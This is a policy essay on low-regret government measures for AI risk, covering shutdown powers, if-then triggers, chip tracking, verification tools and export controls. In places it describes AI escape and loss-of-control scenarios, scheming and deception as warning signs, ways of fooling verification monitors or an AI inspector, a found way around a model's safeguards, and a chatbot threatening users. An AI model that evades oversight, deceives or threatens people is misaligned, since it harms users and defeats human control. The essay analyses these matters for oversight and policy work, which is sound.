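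Sobel's amendment to a cybersecurity bill, *"Last-resort" powers in respect of data centres and AI models* (2026), would make data centres install the necessary equipment, maintain a secure channel to the government and hold regular drills. The House of Lords debated a similar amendment on 1 September but did not vote on it. According to Antipov's Russian article *Британия хочет красную кнопку для ИИ* (2026), the government replied that the bill would already let it order a regulated organisation to stop using a dangerous model and isolate it. The government thought shutting down whole data centres was too crude, since one model may run in several countries and one data centre may serve many unrelated customers. This is a good objection to shutdowns, but the drills and the secure channel would be just as useful for isolating one model.

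American officials can already affect data centres for reasons other than an AI emergency. *Emergency order by US to 'prevent blackouts' could affect data centres* (Combs, 2026) describes an October order that allowed an electricity distributor to switch large customers to back-up power to prevent blackouts. Switching a data centre to back-up power would not stop an AI system, which can run just as well on a generator.

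The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), which Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced in the US House of Representatives in July, would require large AI companies to be able to shut down their models. After a "covered incident", the Secretary of Homeland Security could order a company to suspend accounts or stop a model. A company that refused could face fines of up to $20 million a day. The duties would apply only to companies that earn at least $500 million a year from such models, so the small cloud company in the example would be exempt even if it were American. The bill will lapse in January unless Congress passes it.

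### Exercises

Exercises reveal gaps like these cheaply. A unit of ten specialists would cost about $3.5 million a year at IFP's estimate of $350,000 each, and four exercises a year might add $1 million. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes an AI crisis exercise that RAND has already run four times, using a simulated meeting of the US National Security Council. Serving officials and the cloud companies' night staff should take part in such exercises, because they would have to make the decisions in a real emergency.

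AI companies are holding exercises too. *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* (Curi, 2026) reported that executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies are planning for the political reaction to a catastrophe, most likely a large cyberattack. They want to shape the laws Congress would turn to afterwards. A government that has drafted no legislation of its own would probably end up choosing between the companies' proposals and those of its angriest legislators.

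### If-then rules

An if-then rule commits someone to a particular action if a particular event occurs. For example, if investigators find a model's weights on an outside server, the developer must notify a named official within an hour and the cloud company must suspend the account. People who disagree about how likely a model is to escape can still agree on this rule in advance, so nobody has to debate it during the emergency.

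Several AI companies have if-then rules for dangerous capabilities, but each company's rules bind only that company, which can change them. Mengesha and colleagues note that Anthropic's policy now makes any slowdown depend on whether rivals take measures that Anthropic can verify.

The trigger is the hardest part of an emergency plan to write. Somani and colleagues found no clear threshold for when a loss of control should start an emergency response. Apollo Research reviewed 130 works on loss of control and found that some definitions cover failures already happening in current systems, while others cover only far more advanced AI. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* proposes seven warning signs, including scheming and deception. These are useful for deciding what to investigate, but they require a judgement about what a model is trying to do, so they are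 much harder to confirm than a copy of the model's weights on an unauthorized server.

The trigger in the Kill Switch Act is both too narrow and too broad. It is too narrow because the secretary could act only after an incident had occurred, and because the bill, like the AI Incident Reporting Act, has an exemption for testing that OpenAI might have claimed in July. It is too broad because, outside testing, a covered incident includes any case in which a model pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which might include an AI agent taking a forbidden shortcut on a routine task.

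A trigger that is too sensitive causes false alarms, which lead people to ignore it or demand a weaker one, while a trigger that is not sensitive enough lets the harm grow. The best compromise is to require stronger evidence for more expensive actions. Suppose that an escaped model could do $100 billion of damage. Suspending a few accounts might cost $1 million, which would be worth it for a 1 in 100,000 chance of preventing that damage. Shutting down a service that thousands of businesses depend on might cost $5 billion, so the chance would have to be at least 5%. A loss of that size is realistic, since a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disabled about 8.5 million Windows computers in July 2024 and cost the largest American companies an estimated $5.4 billion.

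In his earlier paper, Mengesha proposed a registry where AI developers, cloud companies, infrastructure operators and government agencies would file their if-then plans. A public authority would check the plans for gaps, such as two organisations each expecting the other to act first. Companies may resist because a written plan limits their discretion. They might accept a confidential registry more readily, and it would avoid showing attackers how to stay below the plans' triggers.

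### Putting a price on a disaster that hasn't happened

The US government already makes insurers estimate the cost of hypothetical terrorist attacks. *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit, 2026) proposes doing the same for AI disasters.

After the attacks of September 2001, insurers had too little past data to price terrorism. Congress responded in 2002 with a programme under which the government pays most losses above a certain level. Since 2016 the Treasury has also run a yearly "data call". Officials describe a hypothetical attack in detail, insurers estimate the losses and who would pay them, and an outside body combines the answers so that the Treasury sees only anonymous totals. All but the smallest insurers have had to take part since 2017, and at least 90% respond. In the 2026 scenario, terrorists crash a cargo plane into data centres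 in Virginia while a cyberattack disables a large cloud provider for up to a week.

The terrorism programme costs $4–7 million a year. A version for AI would estimate the size of a loss but not its probability. That estimate could still be used to calculate how much a programme must reduce the risk to cover its cost. One modelled attack on nuclear plants would cause more than $240 billion of losses. If an AI disaster would cost as much, a $5 million programme of exercises would pay for itself by cutting the yearly chance of that disaster by about 1 in 48,000.

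One objection is that AI catastrophes may look nothing like past events. EconoFact warns that data on past AI harms will often be a weak basis for modelling the most important future risks. Carpenter and colleagues reply that the damage might still take familiar forms that insurers know how to price, such as a cyberattack or an epidemic. This is convincing for those two cases, but much less so for a coup or a permanent loss of control, because no insurance policy would cover most of the harm.

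Carpenter and colleagues also expect underwriting to calm exaggerated fears by giving less weight to the least plausible disasters. That seems doubtful, because insurers price the scenario they are given and don't judge whether it could happen. The Treasury would need technical experts to write believable scenarios, and it should publish a range of losses so that nobody mistakes a single figure for a forecast.

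### Limits on emergency powers

Exercises and price estimates do little harm if AI proves safe, but a shutdown power could do a lot of harm. An official might switch off a model that hospitals and banks depend on. A leader could also use the power to punish a company or silence opponents who rely on its products. In August, a federal court found that the US government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for the company's criticism. The government's threat would have been stronger if officials could also have switched off Anthropic's models.

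The British and American proposals include some safeguards. Under Sobel's amendment, ministers would have to report to Parliament within seven days, and the High Court could cancel an order or award compensation. The Kill Switch Act would require a report to Congress but sets no deadline for it. A company could ask the secretary to reconsider within 48 hours and could also go to court, but it would have to obey in the meantime. Neither proposal sets an end date for a shutdown order.

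Britain's Civil Contingencies Act is a better model for AI shutdown orders than American law, which lets presidents renew national emergencies themselves. The one Jimmy Carter declared over Iran in 1979 was still in force more than 45 years later. Emergency regulations under the British act lapse after seven days unless Parliament approves them, and after 30 days in any case, though ministers can make new ones. An AI shutdown order could lapse after 72 hours unless a judge extended it, and after two weeks unless the legislature agreed to continue it. The official who gave the order should not be able to renew it alone. These time limits should not apply to stolen copies of an AI model, since nobody has a right to run those.

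A few other limits would make abuse harder at little cost in speed:

- A technical body outside the minister's control should state in writing what evidence it has seen. In an extreme emergency it could do so within a day of the order.
- The order should name particular models, accounts or servers, and use the least disruptive step that would work.
- The law should forbid orders based on the opinions that a company, its users or its models express.
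- Hospitals, utilities and banks should keep a back-up that doesn't depend on the same model, and test it during exercises.
- The government should compensate companies for false alarms from general funds, so that no agency hesitates to act because of its own budget.

These rules would give company staff and officials a clear legal reason to refuse an improper order, though they would not stop a president willing to ignore the courts. They would also limit the harm the power could do if AI proves safe, because a mistaken order would usually end within three days.

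## Are chip controls and verification research low-regret?

Research into verifying how other countries use AI chips is low-regret because it is cheap, has ordinary commercial uses and does not commit anyone to a treaty. Keeping records of who buys advanced chips and talking to China about AI risks are also low-regret. Tighter export controls are a strategic bet that may be worth making, depending on how China responds and what American companies do with a longer lead.

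### Why chips matter so much

Developers can copy code and data at almost no cost, but not chips. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) says training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours an international halt to frontier AI development.

Very few firms can make these chips. Nvidia and a few others design them, and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures most of the best ones. TSMC relies on extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest circuits and come only from the Dutch company ASML. Three firms make nearly all of the high-bandwidth memory that sits beside the processor. Most of the finished chips go into large data centres, which are hard to hide because they use as much electricity as a city.

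A government that can track or limit the flow of chips therefore has some influence over who trains frontier models, but much less over who runs them, because running a trained model takes only a small cluster of chips.

### How one side could check the other

If China and the United States agreed to limit automated AI R&D, each would want evidence that the other was complying, but neither would let foreign inspectors read its model weights. IFP describes four kinds of tools that might help verify compliance.

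First, a chip can report on the code it runs. The manufacturer builds a secret key into the chip. When the chip loads a program, it computes a short fingerprint of the code and signs the fingerprint with the key. An outsider can then check that the signature is genuine and that the fingerprint belongs to an approved program. Nvidia's recent chips already do a limited version of this for cloud customers who want to keep their data private. But the party under inspection has physical access to the chip, and a state with a good laboratory might extract the key and sign false reports.

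In a spot check, the data centre keeps a log of its work, and a trusted computer re-runs a random sample to see whether the results match. If 1% of a million logged tasks were forbidden training in disguise, re-running 300 of them would have a 95% chance of catching at least one (1 − 0.99^300), using 0.03% of the computing power. However, the log has to be complete. Different chips also give slightly different answers to the same calculation, so inspectors must tolerate small mismatches, and an operator may be able to hide forbidden training within that tolerance.

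Power meters could help show whether a data center is training a model or serving customers, without access to the chips. When thousands of chips train one model, they work in step, so the building's power use rises and falls in large swings. Serving customers usually takes less power and produces a steadier pattern. IFP thinks the two may be easy to tell apart if nobody is trying to hide anything. An operator who wanted to hide training could run useless calculations to smooth out the swings, though this would slow the work somewhat and use more electricity. Reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by attempting tasks and receiving scores, is probably harder to spot because much of it consists of running the model, as serving customers does.

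The last tool is an AI inspector, chosen by both sides, that would read the secret records, report only whether anyone has broken the agreement, and then have its memory wiped. The inspected party could try to trick it with carefully written text, as people already do with chatbots.

None of these tools is ready, and most exist only as designs. IFP estimates that "barely 50 people" work in the field worldwide, by some optimistic measures. Cryptography can prove that a particular model produced a particular answer, but the proofs take far too much computing power to use on frontier models. Barnett adds that nobody knows how to prove that a developer has deleted every copy of a model. Some rules may be impossible to verify even in principle. IFP's example is a rule allowing reinforcement learning only if it is meant to make a model safer.

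These tools also can't reveal data centres that a state hasn't declared. Intelligence agencies would have to use satellite images, heat sensors, informants and records of chip sales to look for them. A state might refuse to let anyone inspect chips at its military sites, whether or not it was hiding anything there.

### What the research would cost

IFP wants CAISI and the AI industry to lead a consortium that would decide what governments need to verify, fund engineers and coordinate the work. Its main projects would be:

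- Testbeds where engineers can try out verification devices and attempt to break them. One advanced rack of AI servers can cost over $3 million, and a good cluster for prototypes might cost tens of millions.
- Prizes for well-defined problems, such as working out from power readings what a data centre is doing when its operator tries to disguise it. An earlier competition on cryptographic proofs paid out over $4 million and made the software 2 to 11 times faster on average, depending on the category.
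- A larger contest in which teams run real AI workloads, make mock agreements with one another, and win money for cheating undetected or catching a cheat.
- A trial data centre that combines the tools, to find out whether they work together at a reasonable cost.

Two government science agencies, DARPA and the National Science Foundation (NSF), would fund longer-term work. The NSF has already set aside $1.5 billion over ten years for a programme that could pay for some of this work.

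The alternative to good verification is very expensive. Barnett expects that if states didn't trust the monitoring, they might have to switch off their AI chips and let rivals' inspectors confirm it. Suppose the research cost $200 million and such a shutdown cost $100 billion in lost services. The research would pay for itself if it had a 1 in 500 chance of making the shutdown unnecessary.

It would also be useful if AI proved safe. A hospital could check that a cloud company was running the software it had promised and not copying patients' records. AI companies could show one another that they were leaving dangerous virology data out of training, a precaution each might be reluctant to take alone.

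A shortage of people limits this work more than a shortage of money does. CAISI has a small staff and would struggle to lead a consortium now. IFP accepts that philanthropists could start one without the government, but thinks the government's involvement would help bring rival companies together.

### Does the research commit anyone to a treaty?

The United States began Project Vela, a programme to detect nuclear explosions, in 1959, four years before it signed a treaty limiting nuclear tests. The research did not commit the country to signing a treaty. Vela also paid for a worldwide network of seismographs, whose records helped geologists confirm the theory of plate tectonics.

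The same history supports the objection that verification research can raise false hopes. In 1958, Western and Soviet scientists meeting in Geneva agreed that about 180 monitoring posts could police a test ban. Within months, new American data showed that small underground explosions were harder to distinguish from earthquakes than the scientists had thought. The Soviets suspected that the Americans were looking for an excuse, and the 1963 treaty left out underground tests. Governments might similarly sign an AI agreement that relied on meters that someone already knew how to fool. Paying people to defeat the tools should reduce this danger, but IFP admits that a contest can't match a major intelligence service.

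Surveillance is the more serious objection. A device that proves what a data centre is running could help a government find out what its own citizens are doing with AI. Researchers can design tools that verify only a narrow claim, and a power meter reveals much less than a chip that reports what code it is running. But once someone has built an intrusive tool, a later government can require it much more easily. This is a reason to fund the least intrusive tools first and publish the designs, but a fairly weak reason to do no research, since governments that wanted intrusive tools could develop them in secret.

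Foreign governments may also distrust US-designed tools. IFP would accept this risk to start quickly. Publishing the designs would also help reduce this distrust, because Chinese engineers could look for hidden flaws themselves.

### Keeping track of chips

Verification is much easier if governments know where the chips are. IFP wants the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) to keep a registry of advanced AI chips based on manufacturers' sales records. The registry would be cheap because manufacturers already know most of their direct customers, but resale and smuggling would leave gaps.

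Location checks could fill some of these gaps. A server at a known place sends the chip a message, and the chip sends back a signed reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a reply within 10 milliseconds shows that the chip is within about 1,000 kilometres of the server. That is enough to show that a chip sold to Malaysia is not in Beijing, but not to identify the building it is in. Nvidia has developed optional software of this kind. The Chip Security Act, a bill before Congress, would make location checks compulsory. IFP argues that the checks could also help American companies export more chips to friendly countries, because officials would worry less about smuggling.

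Barnett would go further and build chips that stop working unless their location is verified. He would also limit small buyers' direct purchases and encourage them to rent computing power instead, which would keep the chips in a few large data centres. These measures would make tracking more reliable, but neither is low-regret. A fault in the location system could stop a hospital's computers, and a government that controlled the system could switch off an opponent's. Small firms and universities would also depend more on a few cloud companies.

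China has already objected to tracking. In July 2025 its internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, summoned Nvidia to explain alleged "back door" risks in a chip made for the Chinese market, citing American lawmakers' calls for tracking functions. Nvidia said its chips had no back doors. Compulsory checks could give Chinese customers another reason to buy Chinese chips, which the United States would find much harder to count and locate.

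### What the export controls do

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, but not consistently. In January 2026 it began reviewing sales of chips such as Nvidia's H200 case by case instead of refusing them by default, as Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* explains.

IFP estimates that the United States has about 10 times as much AI computing power as China, but a 50- to 100-fold advantage in producing it. For every 100 units of American computing power, China would have 10, of which it would have made only one or two. This rough calculation implies that 80–90% of China's AI computing power comes from foreign chips. IFP says that Chinese companies get access to these chips through licensed sales, smuggling, foreign factories that make chips for Chinese front companies, and rentals at data centres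 abroad. The White House says that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on advanced Nvidia chips rented in Thailand.

Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 and mainly concerns rented access. Exporters now need a licence if they know chips are going to a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China. The threshold for "significant" is equivalent to roughly 760 H200s, less than a tenth of what Barnett thinks a frontier training run needs. Linked data centres count as one, which makes it harder to divide a large order among several sites. Data centres that already serve Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days to get a licence.

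The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for many American-owned operators. So companies with no connection to China will bear some of the cost.

IFP wants Congress to go further. The MATCH Act would press allies to stop selling China deep-ultraviolet immersion machines, an older kind of lithography equipment that Chinese factories still need to make AI chips. In early December, Congress was still considering tighter controls as part of its annual defence bill.

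### Does a larger lead buy time?

IFP thinks tighter controls could raise the computing advantage to well over 100-fold. That would add several months to the American lead. IFP put that lead at about eight months, though most newer estimates are lower. Stopping Chinese companies from training their models on the outputs of American ones might add another seven months, according to an industry estimate. In the best case, the lead could exceed two years.

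Kimi K3 offers some evidence that access to chips matters. It was the best Chinese model when IFP wrote its report, and if the White House is right, Moonshot trained it on American chips. But this doesn't show how much longer the American lead would have been if Moonshot hadn't had those chips.

But the advantage does not last. IFP reports that the computing power needed to train a model of a given ability may be falling at least tenfold each year. At that rate, a Chinese company with a tenth of the computing power could match today's American models in about a year, even without copying them. Export controls also do not make American companies use a longer lead to work on safety.

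### The case against tighter controls

The most common objection is that controls encourage China to make its own chips. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC in November that Chinese companies had ordered few H200s because they were trying to build their own chips, AsiaOne reported. He thought they were "probably many years behind". The small number of orders suggests that selling more chips would no longer keep China dependent on American technology. It doesn't show that the controls caused China's push to make its own chips, because China had already set up a national fund for its chip industry in 2014. The controls have probably made that push more urgent and given Chinese chipmakers more customers.

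Controls on manufacturing equipment weaken this objection because they slow the factories themselves. But if China does build a complete supply chain of its own, verification would become much harder, because the United States would no longer know how many chips China had.

Exporters lose sales as well. In 2025, Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge after the government restricted a chip designed for China. IFP replies that chips are scarce, so a chip China can't buy is sold to someone else. That argument is convincing for Nvidia's best products while the shortage lasts, but less so for equipment makers such as ASML, which made more than a third of its sales in China in 2024. Much of the cost of the MATCH Act would therefore fall on allies.

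Controls may also make the race more dangerous. A government that believes its rival wants to keep it permanently behind has reason to hurry and to hide or stockpile chips. Barnett worries most about smuggled chips because they leave few records. Controls that reduced legal sales but increased smuggling could leave China with fewer chips but make those chips harder to find.

China could retaliate too. In 2025 it restricted exports of rare earths, which manufacturers need for magnets and electronics, in response to American tariffs.

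The evidence that controls ruin talks is weaker. The November rule took effect the day Trump met Xi in Shenzhen, and they still agreed that people should be involved in military decisions that use AI. But CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) reported that some analysts thought the new curbs would test a fragile détente. Nobody can tell what the two leaders would have agreed to without the curbs.

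### What China and the United States have agreed

China publicly opposes the controls but supports talks about safety. Its 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative opposes disrupting the AI supply chain through "technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures". It also calls for AI that stays under human control and that others can review, monitor and trace. Verification could serve that aim, though Chinese officials have not endorsed any particular method.

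The two governments held their first AI dialogue of the year in September, as part of trade talks, according to a Chinese Commerce Ministry spokesman in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Later that month, during Xi's visit to Washington, they agreed to hold another exchange in November and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. *Urgent* (2026), from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, matches the American account on these points. Neither government accepted any limit on AI development.

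The arrangements are still vague. Before the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent hoped to discuss how the US and China could notify each other about risks and to compare methods for testing models, as the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *贝森特：美方将在深圳APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能”* (2026). But EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public statement of who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert.

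In speeches at the Shenzhen summit, Xi called for the United States and China to work together on AI safety, while Trump opposed global rules that might constrain AI (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). A binding treaty therefore looks unlikely soon. The two leaders expect to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

Countries can do quite a lot without a treaty. Officials could agree on what counts as a serious incident and send a test alert. Engineers could compare ways of measuring dangerous abilities, or try out a power meter on a small cluster that holds no secrets. Barnett suggests that each side tell the other where its major AI data centres are. Satellites can already find most of the largest ones, so sharing their locations would reveal little, and a false list would itself be informative.

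These exchanges require little more than officials' time. They could reveal weaknesses in each side's tests, so each side should withhold its most sensitive results. If the AI dialogue is held within trade talks, a quarrel about tariffs could end it. The current trade truce expires on 10 January 2027, according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026). A separate channel between technical staff would be more likely to survive a quarrel and, like a military hotline, would be most useful when relations are bad.

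### Cooperation among AI institutes

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science has ten members, including the United States, Britain, the EU, Japan and Kenya. Their national institutes have tested models together, including AI agents working in several languages. These exercises show whether institutes testing the same model get the same result, which they would need to know before relying on each other's findings.

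China is not a member of the network, but IFP wants the network to work with Chinese institutions on testing, risk guidelines and verification. Other countries matter because American and Chinese companies both use data centres abroad, so an agreement that covered only chips inside the two countries would miss many of the chips these companies use. The network can't make anyone comply, and its members may be slow to agree. But shared tests are useful to any government that buys AI products, whether or not the network helps to enforce a treaty.

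### Judged by IFP's own criteria

IFP recommends all of these measures under the same five criteria, but they don't meet them equally well:

| Criterion | Verification research | Sales records and simple location checks | Tighter export controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targets only dangerous development | Restricts nothing | Restrict nothing by themselves | No, they block chips for harmless uses too |
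| Barely slows the spread of existing AI | Yes | Yes | Slow it in China, may speed it up elsewhere |
| Cheap or useful if the risk is small | Yes | Mostly | Depends on one's view of China |
| Doesn't disadvantage the cautious | Yes | Yes | Only if American companies are the more cautious |
| Hard to misuse | Depends on the design | Depends on who can see the records | Officials could favour some companies over others |

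Export controls do worst on the first criterion, because keeping a chip out of China prevents its use there in hospitals as well as in dangerous experiments. On the third, supporters would say that a military advantage over China is valuable even if AI never causes a catastrophe. They may well be right, but someone who doubts this has no reason to call the controls low-regret. Most of the other measures with a good claim to being low-regret don't depend on any view about China.

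Chip controls preserve the option to sell later, because the United States can lift a restriction in a day but can't recall a chip it has already sold. This favours keeping the existing limits on the most advanced chips while governments learn more about the risks. It is a weaker argument for new restrictions, because the factories China builds in response will remain after the restrictions end.

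## How can a cheap precaution do harm or fall short?

A cheap precaution can do harm if it gives officials a power they later misuse. It can fall short if politicians adopt it instead of something stronger, or if AI advances faster than the government can respond. Most of these problems call for limits on particular measures. The risk that cheap measures will replace stronger ones is more serious, and people who expect a catastrophe soon may see it as reason enough to reject cheap measures.

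### Powers that outgrow their purpose

Bullock (2026) wants governments to build up their capacity to regulate AI but hold off on using most of it. He concedes that a libertarian may worry that agencies with this capacity will start regulating problems that don't exist, and he can't promise that nobody will abuse the new powers. He replies that the public may suddenly demand regulation anyway, and AI companies might then prefer a government that knows how to regulate well.

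American export controls show that a government can stretch a power well beyond its earlier use. Until June 2026 the US government had applied these controls to AI almost entirely by restricting chips. On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from its newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't reliably tell which users were foreign, so within hours it withdrew both models for everyone, as Rozenshtein explains in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026).

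David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said that a trusted partner had found a way around Fable's safeguards that could help someone build a cyber weapon, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic disagreed, saying the method exposed only a few minor vulnerabilities, which the government already knew about and which other public models shared. The government reportedly had no plans to restrict rival models with similar abilities.

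Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls the legal basis for the Commerce Department's export restrictions "novel and uncertain". Commerce cited a rule about military-intelligence uses in certain countries, such as Russia and China, but its order covered foreigners from every country. The department had previously treated cloud computing as a service outside these controls. Commerce lifted the restrictions on 30 June after a review, as Miller reported in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026).

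This case supports the libertarian worry about government powers in general, but it doesn't show that building expertise leads to misuse. Congress had created the power for other purposes, and officials used it even though the government had built very little capacity for regulating AI. Governments that lack good tools for AI will probably use whatever tools they have. A testing body with enough staff might have determined how dangerous the flaw was.

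Governments sometimes give up powers, although it can take years. After the September 2001 attacks, section 215 of the Patriot Act let investigators demand business records for terrorism inquiries. From 2006 a secret court accepted the government's argument that this covered the phone records of millions of Americans. The public learned of the phone records programme in 2013. PCLOB, a federal board that reviews how counterterrorism programmes affect civil liberties, concluded in 2014 that the law had never authorised it. The libertarian Cato Institute quotes the board's finding that it knew of no terrorism investigation in which the programme had made a concrete difference.

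Congress ended the bulk collection in June 2015, after several of the act's surveillance powers had lapsed for a day. A narrower replacement led to only one significant investigation in four years (Setzer, 2020, *Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board Releases Report*). The National Security Agency halted that programme because of its limited value, its cost and problems with the data, according to PCLOB. The legal authority expired in March 2020, except for investigations already under way (Congressional Research Service, *Origins and Impact of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) Provisions*).

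A leak, an outside review and an expiry date all helped to end the phone-records programme. The expiry date is the most dependable of these, because nobody can plan on a leak and a president can disable a review board. In January 2025, Trump left the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board without a quorum by dismissing its three Democratic members.

A chip registry or a shutdown order gives officials a good deal of power that they could misuse, while emergency exercises give them hardly any. Suppose a government with new capacity had a one-in-ten chance of restricting AI heavily even though AI was benign. With the invented costs in the regret table, preparation would then cost 5 units in a benign world instead of 2, and the chance of danger needed to justify it would rise from about 3% to about 8%. Many sceptics would still accept that, but some would not.

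### Options that disappear

The case for starting with cheap measures assumes that a government can still take stronger ones later. Barnett doubts this. If governments eventually wanted to ban the training of very powerful models, they would have to know where the world's AI chips were, and training a dangerous model would have to require more chips than anyone could hide. He lists 15 developments that could make such a ban harder or impossible, and rates five of them as almost impossible to reverse:

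- continued algorithmic progress;
- new kinds of AI that need far less computing power to train, or that gain ability by computing for longer when they run;
- the training of a catastrophically dangerous model;
- the release of such a model;
- the release of models that can survive and spread without human help.

Chips could spread too widely to track, through smuggling and ordinary sales. Most are in large American data centres, but the number in smaller countries is growing quickly. Developers are also getting better at training one model across several sites, which would let them use clusters that are each too small to attract attention.

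Algorithmic progress could make even good tracking useless. Barnett cites estimates that the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. If training a dangerous model took 10,000 chips today, then in two years it would take about 1,100 chips at the slowest rate and three at the fastest. Restrictions on research could slow this progress, but they would be much less effective once AI systems could do the research themselves.

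Political changes could also remove the option. People may come to depend on AI, and AI companies will have more money to lobby against restrictions. A war between China and the United States would make an agreement between them nearly impossible.

Governments may not notice when they lose the option to act. Nobody knows how many untracked chips would be too many, and nobody knows before training a model what it will be able to do. Barnett therefore advises governments to act before they have clear signals.

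Barnett's argument is a serious problem for any plan that relies on waiting for a warning. It is less useful for deciding when to act, because it would support early action in any year, and a government that can't identify the point of no return can't know whether it has already passed it. But most of what he recommends for now is fairly cheap, including reports from developers, research on monitoring chips and talks with China. His argument therefore gives governments a reason to begin with the cheap measures that keep stronger ones possible.

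### When cheap measures replace strong ones

Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, thinks governments now need to go further. He wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026) that safety advocates, including Anthropic, had concentrated on measures that preserve options, such as transparency laws and export controls on chips. "These are not enough," he wrote, "but they have felt like all that was possible."

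Amodei says that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew what form the risks would take, so detailed rules might have created pointless work and missed the main dangers. He thinks the hacking abilities of Claude Mythos Preview changed that. He now wants the government to treat frontier models as the Federal Aviation Administration treats aircraft. It would require tests and audits, and would block or reverse the release of any model that isn't safe enough.

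Anthropic (2026) describes how this might work. Large developers would test their models for four risks: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated research that makes the other three worse. An independent evaluator would then publish a review of each company's risk report. A government agency could step in if the company hadn't done the required work, if the evaluator was unqualified or lacked time or access, or if the company or the evaluator found a significant risk of catastrophe. The agency could seek fines, a ban on new releases until the company fixed the problem, or, in extreme cases, limits on models already in use.

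The proposal includes several possible protections against abuse. The agency might have to ask a court to impose a penalty, and it might not be allowed to act on its own opinion of the risk. It would also have to hold equally capable models to the same standards. The Commerce Department's order, which came days after Amodei's essay, had none of these protections. Anthropic has an interest in holding its rivals to standards it says it already meets, but these protections would help its rivals too.

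The best reply to Amodei is that strict rules need much of the same capacity as mild ones. Officials would have to judge whether evaluators were competent, and Anthropic accepts that a mature system of independent evaluation doesn't exist yet. The Institute for Security and Technology found a similar problem with a milder proposal from OpenAI, under which the evaluator could not block a release. Most of what that system would need hasn't been built yet, and policymakers would have to do much of the work.

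Some people who want to stop frontier AI development also think governments should first build the capacity to stop it. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, call light-touch regulation "extremely unsafe". They want governments to build an "Off Switch", meaning the technical, legal and institutional means to halt AI development on demand, and expect a halt to follow. They think even people who doubt that a halt is needed should want governments to be able to order one.

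However, the overlap is only partial. Barnett writes that slowing or steering AI would take "largely the same" infrastructure as halting it, but the infrastructure he means is close monitoring of chips. Even with excellent reporting laws, a government could still not know where its chips were.

In American states, mild laws have so far been followed by stronger ones. California passed a disclosure law in 2025, and Illinois added outside audits in 2026. Anthropic supported both before it asked for more. This is only weak evidence that mild laws lead to stronger ones, because AI also became visibly more dangerous over the same period. Mild measures are most likely to replace strong ones if a weak federal law pre-empts stricter state laws. Anthropic would accept pre-emption only if the federal law were at least as strong as its own proposal.

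### Waiting for better evidence

A government can also use a cheap measure, such as funding more research, as an excuse to delay. In 2024 Rishi Bommasani and 16 colleagues, including Narayanan, argued that science should guide AI policy and that risks should meet a "high evidentiary standard" before governments committed heavily to a policy. They also wanted more research on marginal risk, the danger that AI adds beyond existing tools such as search engines.

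Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, reply that too high a standard of evidence can prevent the evidence from appearing. Companies choose what to disclose. After Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened some users in February 2023, the company fixed the problem but never published a report on the causes. A good safety record can also mislead people, as Challenger's nine successful flights did before the space shuttle exploded in 1986.

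Industries have exploited such uncertainty before. In 1965, the year after the US Surgeon General concluded that smoking causes lung cancer, a cancer doctor told Congress to take no action on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence".

Casper and colleagues distinguish limits on what developers may do from rules about how they do it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is a limit, while a nutrition label requirement is a rule about process. Weak evidence may justify delaying a ban, but it is a reason to require the label, because the label produces information. Casper and colleagues list 15 measures that would produce evidence about AI, such as registering models and reporting incidents. By their count, as of February 2025 the EU had fully adopted nine of these, while Britain and the United States had each adopted only one, a government AI institute.

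They also complain that five of the 17 people who wrote the 2024 essay had industry ties that it did not disclose. The group later added a note that some affiliations were missing. This criticism is fair, but it doesn't show that the essay's argument was wrong. The two sides are also closer than they appear, because by 2025 Bommasani and colleagues were asking governments to make large AI companies disclose more about safety, and were themselves warning that tobacco and oil companies had exploited uncertainty.

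The remaining disagreement is about how much evidence a government should have before imposing a restriction. Requiring a statistically significant result would often be too strict, because a trial as small as the one with laboratory novices would fail to detect a doubling of their odds of success about two times in three.

Companies may worry that disclosure will lead to stricter rules. Casper and colleagues answer that this would happen only if the information persuaded policymakers, which is the purpose of collecting evidence. This answers the fear of regulation well, but it does little to reassure a company that expects officials to use its reports against it and ignore its rivals' problems.

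### Twenty small costs

Governments have limited attention as well as limited money. Some lists of recommended measures have 20 or more items, and someone has to negotiate, draft and supervise each one.

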